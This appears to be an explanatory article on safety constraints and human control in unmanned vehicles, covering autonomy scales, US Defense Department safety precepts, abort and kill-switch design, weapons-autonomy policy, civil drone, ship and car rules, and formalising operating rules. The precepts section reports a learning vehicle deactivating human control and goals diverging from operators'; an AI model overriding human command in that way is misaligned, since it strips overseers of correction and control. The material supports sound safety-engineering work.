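# Safety constraints and human control in the design of unmanned systems

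## What are safety constraints and human control in an unmanned system?

An unmanned system is a vehicle with no person aboard to control it, together with its control station and the communication links between them. The vehicles include aircraft, boats, submersibles, ground vehicles and spacecraft, and people use them for farming, border surveillance, bomb disposal, search and rescue, and war. The boundaries of the category are a matter of convention. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007), a document of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), excludes missiles, rockets and artillery, and includes a vehicle that can also carry a driver only while it runs without one.

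Many unmanned vehicles now choose some of their own actions, and their designers must ensure that they obey safety constraints and stay under human control. A safety constraint is a condition that must hold throughout operation, such as a minimum altitude or a boundary that the vehicle must not cross. It differs from a goal. If a survey drone photographs only half of a field, it has fallen short of its goal, but the operator can send it back the next day. If it comes down on the road beside the field, it has broken a constraint, and photographing the whole field doesn't make up for that.

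Human control is harder to define because people use the phrase for quite different arrangements, from operating a joystick to drawing a line on a map a day in advance. Knowing where in the machine a person can intervene helps distinguish these arrangements.

### One command, from plan to propeller

A typical design divides the vehicle's decisions into layers. At the top, a mission planner turns a goal into an ordered plan. Below it, a task executive starts each task, checks whether it has finished and picks the next. At the bottom, a low-level controller makes the small, constant corrections that keep the vehicle on its path. Sensors supply all the layers with measurements, and actuators (motors, rudders, valves) turn the controller's commands into motion. A data link connects the vehicle to the control station, where the operator sends commands and monitors the data the vehicle sends back.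 The operator is the person authorised to command the vehicle at that moment.

PX4, an open-source autopilot for drones that also runs on boats, rovers and submarines, is organized in roughly this way, with a module called the navigator in place of the executive. The simplest PX4 vehicle carries a single flight controller, a small computer that often has motion sensors, a compass and a barometer built in. Other vehicles add a companion computer, or mission computer.

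Suppose an operator wants photographs of a field beside a road. At the control station, the operator draws a rectangle around the field, sets a height of 60 metres and presses start. Planning software fills the rectangle with parallel flight lines and sends them over the link to the drone as a list of waypoints. The navigator uses the first waypoint to issue a setpoint, or target value, for the drone's position. Meanwhile, an estimator uses the sensor readings to estimate the drone's position and tilt. The position controller compares the estimated position with the setpoint and calculates the tilt and thrust needed to close the gap. The mixer then converts the required forces into a command for each motor, allowing for the motors' positions around the centre of gravity. The drone moves, the sensors register the movement, and the cycle repeats until the drone reaches the waypoint and the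 navigator moves on to the next one.

The layers run at very different speeds. Most of the inertial sensors in a PX4 vehicle, which measure acceleration and rotation, take 1,000 samples a second, and their drivers publish combined readings 250 times a second. The navigator runs considerably slower. A person could not correct several motors at the lower layers' pace, so even an operator with a joystick only specifies a movement, and the software controls the motors to produce it.

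Where a safety constraint sits in this stack matters a good deal. The mixer already enforces some limits, but it works with forces and motor commands. It has no map, and it cannot tell the field from the road. A rule about the road has to live higher up, in software that has both a position estimate and the boundary. Faults are a second consideration. PX4's modules share one region of memory, so a programming error in one of them could in principle corrupt another, including a module that guards the boundary. (Its developers describe separate memory for each module as possible with little effort.)

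### When a state counts as safe

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) distinguishes a system's state from its mode. A state is a condition in which a system or one of its subsystems can exist, such as "motors running", and each can be in only one state at a time. A mode describes what the system is being used for, such as maintenance, training, transit or carrying out the mission. A safe state is one that poses an acceptable level of risk for the current mode and environment.

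The department gives the example of "weapons armed", a state whose safety depends on the vehicle's mode. It is not safe during logistics or preparations for deployment, but it counts as safe to everyone except the enemy while the vehicle is engaging a target.

The same problem arises with the survey drone, which has no weapon. Turning the motors off is safe when a technician's fingers are near the propellers, but it is about the worst option when the drone is 60 metres above a road. A designer who writes "on any fault, go to the safe state" still has to do the hard part, which is defining the safe state according to what the vehicle is doing and what lies beneath it. Any abort function, meaning a command or automatic action that ends the mission and moves the vehicle to a safe state, needs the same definition.

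The glossary of the same guide has a stricter definition, under which a system in a safe state "can perform no harm to humans, or other entities". An armed weapon doesn't meet that definition in any mode, and neither does a drone in the air, since it can always fall. The definition by acceptable risk is more useful for a moving vehicle, but it requires somebody to decide how much risk is acceptable.

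Constraints also depend on modes. "Stay above 30 metres" is a sensible rule during the survey but can't be followed during take-off and landing, so the rule has to include the modes in which it applies. The U.S. Department of Defense takes a similar approach to safety analysis on a larger scale. Each combination of modes corresponds to a set of states, and the analyst works out which states are safe and what happens in the transitions. Machine learning complicates this analysis because a system that keeps learning may create states, and even modes, that no analyst has listed.

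### Steering, approving, vetoing and setting limits

Four arrangements commonly go by the name of human control. What separates them most sharply is what happens when the operator does nothing.

In steering, the operator directs the vehicle's movement continuously, for example by pushing a stick to move a drone along the edge of a field. If the operator lets go, the drone has no further instruction, and if the link fails, steering ends at once.

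With approval in advance, the software proposes an action and a person must accept it before the system acts. The drone finishes its last line, detects a gap in the photographs and plans a second pass over the eastern corner. It then hovers until the operator accepts, treating no response as a refusal. The U.S. Department of Defense calls this "semi-autonomous" or "human in the loop", terms that cover both approving an action on the spot and approving a set of targets beforehand. The two differ more than the shared terms suggest, because a person who approves something an hour early is relying on information that will be an hour old when the system acts.

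In supervised autonomy, or "human on the loop", the operator has a veto. The drone reports that it is starting the second pass and starts it without waiting for approval, but the operator can cancel it. The veto protects people only if the operator is watching, understands what the drone is about to do and has time to stop it.

The last form, setting limits, happens before launch. The operator draws a geofence (a virtual boundary that the vehicle must not cross) along the road, caps the height at 100 metres and the flight at 25 minutes, and lets the drone plan its work within these limits. The department recommends similar limits on how long an autonomous function runs, where it operates and how much control it has over the vehicle's motion. Under the procedure Demmick described in a 2018 briefing on the safety of military unmanned systems, whoever assigns a task sets its limits at the same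 time, then checks the resulting plan against them. In semi-autonomous operation, a human does the checking. Otherwise software has to do it, for example through run-time assurance, an architecture that monitors the main controller and replaces or modifies its unsafe commands.

The main advantage of limits is that they need no data link, but they cover only situations that somebody anticipated. If a child walks into the middle of the field, the drone is still inside its fence, below its ceiling and within its 25 minutes. An operator with a veto could respond to the child, but not if their only control was setting the limits the day before.

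A single flight can use all four, and operators can change the mix during it. The U.S. Department of Defense uses the term "flexible autonomy" for the ability to switch autonomous behaviours on or off after deployment without reprogramming. It also separates command from control. The control entity directs the vehicle at a given moment and may be a person or software. The command entity grants that authority, can take it back, and is always a person. Under this scheme, a drone flying itself still has a human commander, but the commander can use that authority effectively only if they know enough about the situation in time to act.

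### Why a single scale of autonomy misleads

These arrangements can be ranked on a scale from direct joystick control to full machine independence. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how people remotely operate undersea vehicles, especially their manipulators and sensors, introduced the best-known scale, which has ten levels. At level 1, the human makes all the decisions. At level 5, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves. At level 6, it selects an action and informs the human in time to stop it. At level 10, the computer decides whether to do the job and whether to tell the human.

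The ladder works well for describing how a person and a computer share one decision. Levels 5 and 6 correspond to the survey drone's approval and veto. The ladder works poorly for grading a whole vehicle, because one vehicle can operate at several levels. The drone balances on its motors without human input, flies its lines subject to a veto, and perhaps needs permission to land anywhere but its launch point. The ladder also has no level for limits set before launch, so a drone near level 10 inside a tight fence may be under firmer control than a drone at level 6 with no fence and an inattentive operator.

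One remedy is to grade the automation of each step in a function separately. *A Framework for Dynamic Architecture and Functional Allocations for Increasing Airspace Autonomy*, a NASA-led study of remotely piloted aircraft by Sakakeeny, Idris and colleagues, divides each function into four steps: acquiring information, assessing its impact, planning a solution and carrying it out. For keeping aircraft apart, this means collecting positions and intentions, predicting a conflict, computing a manoeuvre and flying it. Software might do the first two steps alone and leave the third to a pilot. The framework has five levels of automation, from human control to fully automated control, and a separate axis for where control is located, from a central body such as an air traffic service to the individual vehicles.

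Huang and colleagues took another route and asked what the machine is being independent *at*. A washing machine needs no human help during a wash cycle, yet nobody thinks of it as highly autonomous. An ant needs no operator at all. The NIST framework therefore rates three things separately:

- mission complexity, which covers such matters as time limits, required precision and collaboration with other vehicles;
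- environmental complexity, which covers terrain, weather, obstacles and radio interference, among others;
- human independence, which covers how much of the sensing, planning and acting the vehicle does for itself.

Some of the measures are concrete. On a scale of 0 to 10 for human independence, 0 is remote control. Around level 1 a human supplies waypoints and interacts for 66 to 95% of the time; around level 4 the human approves decisions and the share is 36 to 65%; around level 7 the human supplies only strategic goals and it falls to between 6 and 35%. For the environment the framework proposes a ratio:

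$$\text{environmental complexity} = \frac{\text{choices open to the vehicle}}{\text{choices that achieve the task}}$$

The ratio is 1 in a vast, flat, empty field, where every move is acceptable, and infinite where no move is. Huang and colleagues saw that the ratio misses some kinds of difficulty. It may still be 1 on a bridge barely wider than the vehicle, although crossing the bridge takes far more precision, so they added a separate grading for how tight the clearances are.

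The framework's contributors generally thought that averaging the three ratings into one number would over-simplify. In their figures, ratings of 5, 5 and 5 for mission, environment and independence have the same average as 2, 5 and 8, or 7, 2 and 6. The second set could be a machine that does an easy job nearly alone and the third a machine that does a hard job in easy surroundings, and a safety engineer would worry about different things in each. An average can also hide a weakness in one component. A vehicle with poor perception cannot support sophisticated tactics, however well its planning software scores, so in such a case Huang and colleagues would use the lower score instead of the mean.

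The framework is more useful as a vocabulary than as a measuring tool, because its contributors left the weights and several of the scales unfinished and acknowledged that the mission and environment axes overlap. Later practice did not settle on the same axes. *Systems Engineering of Autonomy* (Woudenberg, 2020), which reports the work of a Lockheed Martin team, used independence, intelligence and collaboration. The team had found that ten major US government organisations defined autonomy differently and that the definitions changed from year to year. The US Department of Defense avoids some of this confusion by applying the term to functions. It states that "No UxS is fully autonomous" (UxS means unmanned system), but that such a system can perform autonomous functions.

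A more serious omission for human control is that the NIST measures of independence record how much an operator intervenes, but not whether the operator could intervene. Two drones whose operators each use the controls for 5% of the flight score the same, even if one has a reliable link and a tested stop command and the other has neither.

### Able to act alone, and still stoppable

An unmanned vehicle must be able to act alone when its operator cannot intervene, but the operator must still be able to stop it at other times. Radio links fail, and Sakakeeny and colleagues point out that a remote pilot who has lost the link cannot send the aircraft any commands, so the aircraft has to be able to operate safely by itself. Even with a perfect link, the operator may be busy. In one of their examples, a single pilot handles four aircraft at once: one has just taken off, one is en route, one is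 taxiing at another airport, and one is joining the traffic at a small airfield with no control tower.

An unmanned vehicle must stop when its operator tells it to, and it must operate safely when it loses contact with the operator. Either requirement would be easy to meet alone. A vehicle that halts whenever it lacks instructions is simple to stop, but an aeroplane cannot halt in mid-air and a rover should not halt on a level crossing. A vehicle that ignores its operator after launch keeps working when the link breaks, but the operator cannot stop it. Meeting both requirements is difficult because the same software must distinguish between an operator who is absent, one who is content to watch, and one who wants the flight to end.

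Suppose the survey drone is on its seventh line when a hill blocks the signal. For the next forty seconds, it must keep clear of the road, monitor its battery and either continue or return home, relying on limits the operator set before launch. When the link returns, the operator has just seen a rescue helicopter approaching at low altitude and presses stop. The software, which had been operating without commands, must now abandon its plan and stop.

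## What do official requirements say about human control?

The stop command could end the survey drone's flight only because somebody had built it, and designers mostly build what a customer or regulator requires. One of the most detailed official lists of requirements for unmanned vehicles comes from the US military. Six working groups from the armed services, NASA, NIST, industry and universities prepared the first version, the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007). The department issued the successor, its precepts guide, in August 2021.

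Both guides are built around safety precepts, which are short, general statements of what a safe system should achieve and leave the solution to the designer. The 2021 guide has 36 precepts. Nine programmatic precepts (PSP) are for the office that buys the system, twelve operational precepts (OSP) cover its use, and fifteen design precepts (DSP) are for its engineers. The one-line precepts are often vague, so much of the substance is in an appendix that gives the scope, rationale, examples and detailed considerations for each one.

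The two editions differ on who may be in charge. The 2007 guide called whoever exercises immediate control the "authorized entity", and its contributors expected that people might give up control to the vehicle completely. The 2021 guide replaced that term with its separate control and command entities, which keeps command with humans.

Nearly every precept contains the word "should", so a programme can depart from one if it records an engineering rationale, which the official with authority to accept the resulting risk should review and approve. At the first major programme review, the programme office presents the precepts it intends to follow, and later reviews check the programme against them.

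### Knowing that the software is in charge, and taking over

Under OSP-6, the operator should know throughout the mission when the vehicle is using autonomous behaviours. The department is mainly worried that an operator could accidentally start a hazardous or unpredictable function. It therefore recommends that controls for AI functions be separate from the others and look clearly different. It also recommends partitioning AI functions from the rest of the software, which lets engineers verify the conventional parts independently.

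The department accepts fairly modest means of keeping the operator aware: labels on the controller, diagrams in the manual, or training. A survey drone's operator can see from a button labelled "auto survey" what pressing it will do, but needs a live display to know ten minutes later whether the drone is still flying the original lines or has begun a second pass. Under DSP-3, which covers command and control, the vehicle should report its actual status on request as well as the status the operator commanded.

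Under OSP-9, the operator should be able to take control of the vehicle "as appropriate and feasible". According to the appendix, this applies when an intruder has compromised the system, some function has degraded, or the vehicle has been damaged. Its examples include a manual override switch, but in practice the designer also has to provide a route for the operator's commands to reach the low-level controller without depending on the failed software, a control station that shows enough for a person to steer by, and a link fast enough for steering.

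The department explains the qualifier in one sentence, which acknowledges that a takeover may not be achievable in some situations or environments. A submersible deep under water, for example, may have no usable radio link. But the guide has no test for either "appropriate" or "feasible", and feasibility depends partly on choices the designer has already made. Suppose a manufacturer fits a patrol boat with a cheap satellite link that delays every command by several seconds. Nobody can steer that boat by hand through a busy harbour, so the manufacturer can argue that manual control is not feasible and leave it out. On this reading, the precept requires less of that boat than of a competitor's better design with a fast link.

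Documentation closes only part of this gap. Programme offices should document how they adhere to each precept and why, so a reviewer can ask why a takeover is infeasible and whether a better link would change that. Formal approval of added risk, however, is for programmes that do not apply a precept. A designer who relies on the qualifier can argue that the design applies OSP-9 in full, so there is no deviation to approve.

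A designer could use that argument to omit the manual mode, the steering controls and the link that supports them. The argument does not apply to the abort function, the safe state after a failure or the ban on subverting human command, because the precepts on these have no such qualifier. Where no human can approve or supervise an autonomous function in time, the department also recommends "deterministic checkpoints", which can be simple, verifiable software that keeps the function within set limits.

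### Stopping the vehicle

Two precepts cover aborting a mission. Under OSP-10, the operator should be able to abort "if appropriate and feasible". Under DSP-8, the system should have an abort function that moves it to a safe state, with no qualifier in the precept itself. A vehicle therefore always needs a way to abort, even though its operator may not always be able to trigger it. The department recommends that the vehicle also be able to start an abort itself in response to internal faults or tampering with critical parts, such as the engine or battery housing.

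If the operator has a stop command, the department recommends that it be distinct from manual control and separate from the AI software, so that it works as a "back door" past any AI function that would otherwise block it. The command may also need its own pathway, because a single failure could otherwise disable both the normal controls and the stop. On the survey drone, this could mean a second radio receiver connected to a simple circuit that starts a landing. A stop icon that sends its message through the computer planning the drone's passes would not give the same protection.

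Another recommendation in the same table is that, if software is the control entity, the operator should be able to order it to abort the mission. This fits awkwardly with the previous recommendation because the order is useful only while the software still works, and a malfunction is one of the most likely reasons to abort. A designer who provides the order through software but omits the separate pathway has implemented only the weaker part of the precept.

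An abort does not have to stop everything a system is doing. The department recommends that designers list the functions an operator can abort, which may include movement, a firing sequence, machine learning or a particular autonomous behaviour. In one of its examples, a drone flying a fixed pattern meets another aircraft, and the abort ends the pattern and sends the drone to a different waypoint. Vehicles that operate as a group also need individual aborts, in case one fails to act on a group command.

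The physical control has to be hard to press by accident and quick to use in an emergency. DSP-15 standardises controls across vehicles, and the department's example is a kill switch that is in the same place on every platform and needs two independent actions in a fixed order. The operator must be able to complete both actions before an accident happens, but the department sets no time limit in seconds and refers designers to human-factors guidance, so each programme has to work out its own figure. If the survey drone is flying at 15 metres a second towards a road 45 metres away, the operator's reaction, both switch actions, the link delay and the drone's braking must all fit within three seconds.

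DSP-11 covers failures to which no operator responds. After a failure that affects safety, the vehicle should move to a preconfigured safe state and mode. In one example, the steering cable on an unmanned boat snapped, and the boat went into its preset safe state and spun until it ran out of fuel. The department observes that a remote shut-off switch would have been an alternative. In another example, a drone loses its link just after receiving an order to fire. When the link returns, the drone and its weapons should go to the planned or expected state. The department suggests that designers limit how long an undelivered message stays valid, because an old order could otherwise take effect after the situation has changed.

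### Whose commands count

A vehicle that accepts a stop command from anyone is open to sabotage. Under DSP-2, a vehicle should carry out only valid commands from its control entity. It should check that the sender has authority and accept only one such sender at a time, even where several control stations can reach several vehicles. It should also check that the command is valid, meaning that the vehicle is able and allowed to perform it in its current mode. If either check fails, the vehicle should refuse the command, report the refusal and take a predefined action, which may be to do nothing.

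Handover between operators is a weak moment for these checks, and OSP-12 prescribes a sequence for it:

1. If the two operators are in different places, they establish two-way communication.
2. The first operator keeps control while the second station receives all the data it needs to operate the vehicle.
3. The second station confirms that it has the data.
4. The first operator sends a message telling the second to take control.

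The process should be deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same result. This prevents a gap in which nobody controls the vehicle. The department acknowledges that the sequence may fail if the first station has a technical fault, and that another operator may then have to take control without that station. A designer who provides for this emergency needs to authenticate the second station carefully, since an intruder would also request control without the first operator's cooperation.

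Under PSP-5, the guide's strongest statement of human authority, the buying office should ensure that the vehicle cannot subvert an authorised human's command or control. The appendix allows periods of autonomous control but "no circumstance" in which the vehicle overrides human control or a human's request to regain it. In the department's example, a vehicle learning to get around obstacles deactivates human control and has a collision the operator could have prevented.

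The department's reason for human command is that a vehicle's goals may diverge from those of the people it serves, through bias, unwanted learning or its own reasoning. The department says it is "completely unknown" whether any design can achieve full autonomy and also prevent such divergence. Human command thus protects against a fault that engineers do not know how to rule out, and making it conditional on the software's agreement would defeat its purpose.

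PSP-5 and DSP-2 can conflict. Suppose the survey drone's operator takes over and steers towards the road, but the geofence software stops the drone at the boundary. This looks correct under DSP-2, since a valid command cannot violate a predefined rule, but under PSP-5 the drone has overridden a human. One way to reconcile them is to treat the geofence as an earlier human decision, made by someone with more authority than the operator. The department leaves each programme to define the division of authority between vehicle and human clearly enough to enforce it in the design.

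### Switching learning off

Under OSP-11, the operator should be able to disable the vehicle's learning mode, again with no exception for feasibility. Testers validate the decision logic the vehicle has at the time of the test. If the vehicle keeps learning, it changes that logic and invalidates the test. It may also start to differ from other vehicles of the same model, so that evidence about one no longer applies to the rest.

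Engineers have to isolate the learning function from the behaviours the vehicle has already learned, so that the switch can turn off learning and leave those behaviours intact. With learning disabled, the vehicle may still collect data and draft new decision logic, but it must not act on that logic. Under DSP-13, newly learned behaviour should not affect safety functions until someone has validated it.

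The department does not forbid learning during a mission, but treats it as a trade-off between the value of the new behaviour and the risk of using unvalidated logic. It also suggests setting confidence limits on a learned model. If a prediction falls outside those limits, the vehicle rejects that option and refers the decision to a person, which assumes that someone is available.

### Human judgment over the use of force

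US policy treats control of a weapon separately from control of the vehicle that carries it. The main document is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Defense Department issued in November 2012 and updated in January 2023. The update left the core unchanged, according to the official news article *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). The directive sets conditions for developing and using autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It does not prohibit any particular weapon, Michael Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters (Breaking Defense, 2023).

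The directive's central condition, which differs from OSP-9, is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, this does not require manual control of the weapon, but broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use it. People can make those decisions well before the weapon acts. The directive also requires that humans be able to intervene if a weapon starts to operate in unintended ways, according to the summary in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies.

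The 2021 safety guide, which refers to the 2012 version of the directive, applies the policy to design. Under OSP-8, a weapon should fire only with human consent, or with the consent of a software control entity applying criteria that an operator set or verified beforehand. Launching the vehicle can itself count as authorisation to fire. Under DSP-14, software should select and engage only targets that an authorised human has predefined, and the authorisation should expire after a period suited to the mission. If the target is a person, a human operator must make the final decision unless senior officials have reviewed and approved the system.

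DSP-4 protects the firing circuit by requiring separate messages for arming and firing, each resulting from a distinct action by the control entity. The vehicle must receive the messages in the right order, and they should not both originate on board.

A weapon could therefore satisfy the directive without anyone being able to steer it. Its operator might choose an area, a type of target and a time limit, then launch it and wait. Conversely, an operator with continuous manual control might exercise very little judgment, approving every target the software proposes without looking at the evidence. The weakness of the directive's standard is the word "appropriate". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the term has lacked a clear definition.

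In 2026 the president and a Senate committee both moved to change these rules. On 5 June, President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. The order also called for "rigorous oversight" without specifying who would conduct it, according to Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Peter Hegseth, asking what would protect people if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. The January 2023 version was still in force then. The 90 days ran out in early September, so anyone designing a weapon after that will need to check which version applies.

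The Senate Armed Services Committee put provisions on autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association, most of the language comes from a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and substantial parts come from another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and partly define it. Systems would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or terminate, and have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. They would also have to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and keep records of how they selected targets. The committee also proposed a repository of failures and near misses, and a ban on using AI or autonomy to decide on a nuclear launch.

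These duties resemble several of the safety precepts, but they would have the force of law. As the Arms Control Association describes them, they also make no exception for cases where manual control is infeasible. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor at Caucasus International University, told Small Wars Journal that without ways of holding people accountable, the bill might preserve the appearance of human control while actual control eroded. The committee gave the job of checking these systems under realistic conditions to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration had proposed cutting by two-thirds.

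The committee sent the bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. By mid-October the full House had passed its own version, but the comparison by Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* still used the Senate committee's text. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include safeguards in the final act, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. A later House text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December and contains a section on operational autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels. It was still an unnumbered bill, so the Senate committee's provisions on human judgment were not yet law.

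### Civil rules for drones, ships and cars

Civil regulators start from a different position because the vehicles they regulate share airspace, shipping lanes and roads with people who never agreed to take part. They answer the same practical questions about human intervention in quite different ways.

| Rules | Who must be able to intervene | By what means | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Part 107, small drones | The remote pilot in command | Directing the aircraft within sight | Immediately, if someone else is at the controls; otherwise no fixed time |
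| US Part 108, flights beyond visual line of sight, as proposed in August 2025 | A flight coordinator | High-level commands through simplified controls | No fixed time |
| International Maritime Organization (IMO) principles for autonomous ships, 2023 | A human master, on board or elsewhere | Left open | "When necessary" |
| UN Regulation No. 157, automated lane keeping | The driver in the seat | Steering or braking | At any time; normally at least 10 seconds between a request to take over and an automatic stop |

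Part 107 of the US aviation regulations covers drones weighing less than 55 pounds (25 kilograms). It permits automated flight, but the remote pilot in command must be able to direct the drone so that it complies with the rules. The pilot must also ensure that the drone will pose no undue hazard if they lose control of it for any reason. Someone without a licence may fly the drone under the pilot's direct supervision, provided the pilot can immediately take over.

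Much of the protection in Part 107 comes from limiting how far the drone can be from its pilot. The pilot must be able to see the drone with unaided vision throughout the flight, although a visual observer may do the watching. A person may fly only one drone at a time unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver. The survey drone would have broken the line-of-sight rule when it went behind the hill, before its link failed.

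The FAA's proposed Part 108 would remove this protection, because nobody can watch a delivery drone from several kilometres away. It would replace the pilot with an operations supervisor, who is responsible for the whole operation, and flight coordinators, who oversee the flights. The FAA expected software to fly the aircraft, with staff giving instructions such as a change of route. In the terms of the military guide, the coordinator could abort or redirect a flight but generally could not take manual control. These details come from the August 2025 proposal, and the FAA can change them in a final rule.

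In 2023 an IMO working group agreed that every autonomous ship, whatever its level of autonomy, should have a human master, the person legally in charge of the ship. The master need not be on board but should have the means to intervene when necessary. This wording does not specify whether intervening means steering the ship, ordering it to stop or changing its route, or how much delay is tolerable. The plan the IMO adopted in 2025 scheduled a voluntary code for adoption in May 2026, followed by a period for gathering experience, and a mandatory code to take effect in 2032.

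UN Regulation No. 157 is the most specific about timing. It applies to cars that keep themselves in lane on certain roads with a driver in the seat. These are not strictly unmanned vehicles, but they involve the same handover from software to a person. The driver can override the system by steering or braking. When the system reaches its limits, it issues a transition demand, a warning to the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre to bring itself to a stop. It must normally wait at least 10 seconds after the demand before starting the manoeuvre, but it may start at once after a severe failure.

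The regulation also allows the system to reduce or suppress the driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. Read literally, PSP-5 would rule out this exception. The UN forum responsible for vehicle rules had set June 2026 as its target for a broader regulation on automated driving systems, including those that operate with no driver in the vehicle.

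## How is an operating rule turned into something a machine can check?

Official rules for unmanned vehicles contain phrases that only a trained person can interpret, such as "when necessary" and "as appropriate". Before a computer can follow a rule, engineers have to restate it as a condition that is either true or false at every moment of the mission.

Suppose a port hires an unmanned boat to survey its berths with sonar. The harbour master tells the operators not to enter the harbour exclusion zone without permission. Anyone who works in the port understands this rule, but to make the boat obey it, engineers have to work out what the rule protects, choose measurements that reveal a violation, write the condition, assign a component to enforce it, and test the result.

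### From hazard to written prohibition

The first step is to identify the hazard, because the same wording can serve different purposes. If the zone protects divers, the main danger is a turning propeller, and a boat that drifts in with its engine off does little harm. If the zone hides a submarine from cameras, a boat can do harm from outside it. In this example, tankers unload fuel in the zone, so the hazard is a collision with a tanker, and a drifting boat is also a problem.

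The engineers next write a negative requirement, which states what the system must never do: "The boat shall not enter the exclusion zone unless it holds a valid permission from the harbour master." Positive requirements state what a system must do, such as detect a certain share of underwater objects. In *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Fasano and Silva (2026) give examples of negative requirements. Some ban certain types of target, certain manoeuvres near sensitive infrastructure, or unauthorised entry into particular regions. Others set the conditions under which a vehicle must abort.

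Fasano and Silva argue that military programmes rarely manage such prohibitions as formal requirements. The prohibitions tend to appear in safety analyses, policy documents and operators' procedures, where no single person is responsible for keeping them up to date. This matters more when developers keep retraining the vehicle's software.

Their remedy is to put each negative requirement in the programme's requirements baseline, the approved list that engineers can change only through a formal process. Each should trace back to a specific hazard, law or policy, and forward to the interfaces and tests that depend on it. They also want the wording to be independent of any supplier's design, so that the buyer can replace the software and keep the requirement.

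The link to the hazard is useful years later. If the tankers move to another berth, an engineer can see why the prohibition exists and ask whether the port still needs it. Without the link, the engineer may keep a pointless restriction or delete a vital one because it slows the survey.

### Choosing what to measure

"Zone", "enter" and "permission" each need a measurable equivalent. The zone becomes a list of coordinates on a particular edition of the chart. Entering is harder to define because the boat's satellite receiver measures the position of its antenna, and the bow may be several metres ahead of it. The engineers could define $d$ as the distance from the antenna to the nearest edge of the zone, positive outside and negative inside, and allow for the bow separately.

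Permission becomes a digital record that identifies the issuer, the boat and the zone and gives a start and end time. A harbour master who says "go ahead" over a voice radio gives permission without creating such a record. The engineers must either let an operator enter the spoken permission by hand or have the boat disregard it. They must also decide how long the boat can rely on a record without fresh confirmation, since the harbour master may withdraw permission while the boat is out of contact.

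Even a word like "right" must be defined precisely before a machine can check it. *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (Nelson, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for a person to direct a nearby drone with gestures, speech or buttons. An operator who says "go right" could mean their own right or the drone's. The drone therefore faces the operator and interprets every direction from the operator's point of view, so it obeys "go right" by moving to its own left. Because this arrangement fails when the drone turns away from the operator, Nelson and colleagues excluded turns from the movements their prototype could carry out.

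### Inequalities on the vehicle's state

An inequality is the simplest formal condition. For the boat it could be

$$d \ge e + r + b$$

where $e$ allows for position error and the length of the bow, $r$ is the distance the boat covers before its engine responds, and $b$ is its braking distance. Suppose $e$ is 10 metres and the boat is heading for the zone at 5 metres a second. If the engine takes 2 seconds to respond, $r$ is also 10 metres. If the boat then slows by 0.5 metres per second every second, $b$ is 25 metres. Without permission, the boat must start to brake at least 45 metres from the line. (A full calculation would cover all speeds, headings and currents and would yield the safe set, the conditions from which the boat can still avoid every future violation.)

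Nelson and colleagues use inequalities to limit what an operator can ask for. Their software treats each gesture or spoken command as a request and matches it to a short movement of at most 1 metre horizontally or half a metre vertically. When the drone becomes ready for requests, it records its position as an anchor, $(x_A, y_A, z_A)$, and each movement must stay within a sphere around it, for example with a radius of 5 metres:

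$$(x-x_A)^2+(y-y_A)^2+(z-z_A)^2 \le 5^2$$

Suppose the drone is 3 metres forward of its anchor, 3 metres to one side and 2 metres above it. The left-hand side is 9 + 9 + 4 = 22, which is within the limit of 25. Moving another metre forward would raise it to 29, so the software can shorten the movement along the same path to about 46 centimetres. Further inequalities set minimum distances from the ground and other drones, a maximum speed, a minimum confidence in the drone's position and a maximum age for data about its neighbours.

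A computer can check such conditions many times a second, but a condition can be checked correctly and still be badly chosen. Nelson and colleagues update the anchor with each new request, and no single movement exceeds 1 metre, so the drone will never come near the edge of the 5-metre sphere. Twenty requests to go forward could take it 20 metres from where it began, if it kept clear of terrain, other drones and any geofence. If the designers meant the sphere to keep the drone near its starting point, they would need a second, fixed anchor.

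### Temporal logic for order and time

An inequality describes a single moment, but the harbour rule also requires the permission to come before the entry. Temporal logic is a notation for statements about sequences of events. It adds a few symbols to ordinary logic, including $\Box$ for "always", $\bigcirc$ for "at the next step" and $\Diamond$ for "at some later time". The symbols $\neg$, $\land$ and $\rightarrow$ mean "not", "and" and "if … then".

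A first attempt at the harbour rule might be

$$\Box(\text{inside} \rightarrow \text{permitted})$$

or "at every moment, if the boat is inside the zone, it has permission". This looks right until the harbour master withdraws permission while the boat is surveying a berth. The boat is instantly in violation although it has done nothing wrong, and it has no way to comply at once. It is better to have one rule for crossing the line and another for leaving:

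$$\Box((\neg\text{inside} \land \bigcirc\,\text{inside}) \rightarrow \text{permitted})$$

$$\Box((\text{inside} \land \neg\text{permitted}) \rightarrow \Diamond_{\le 5\text{ min}}\,\neg\text{inside})$$

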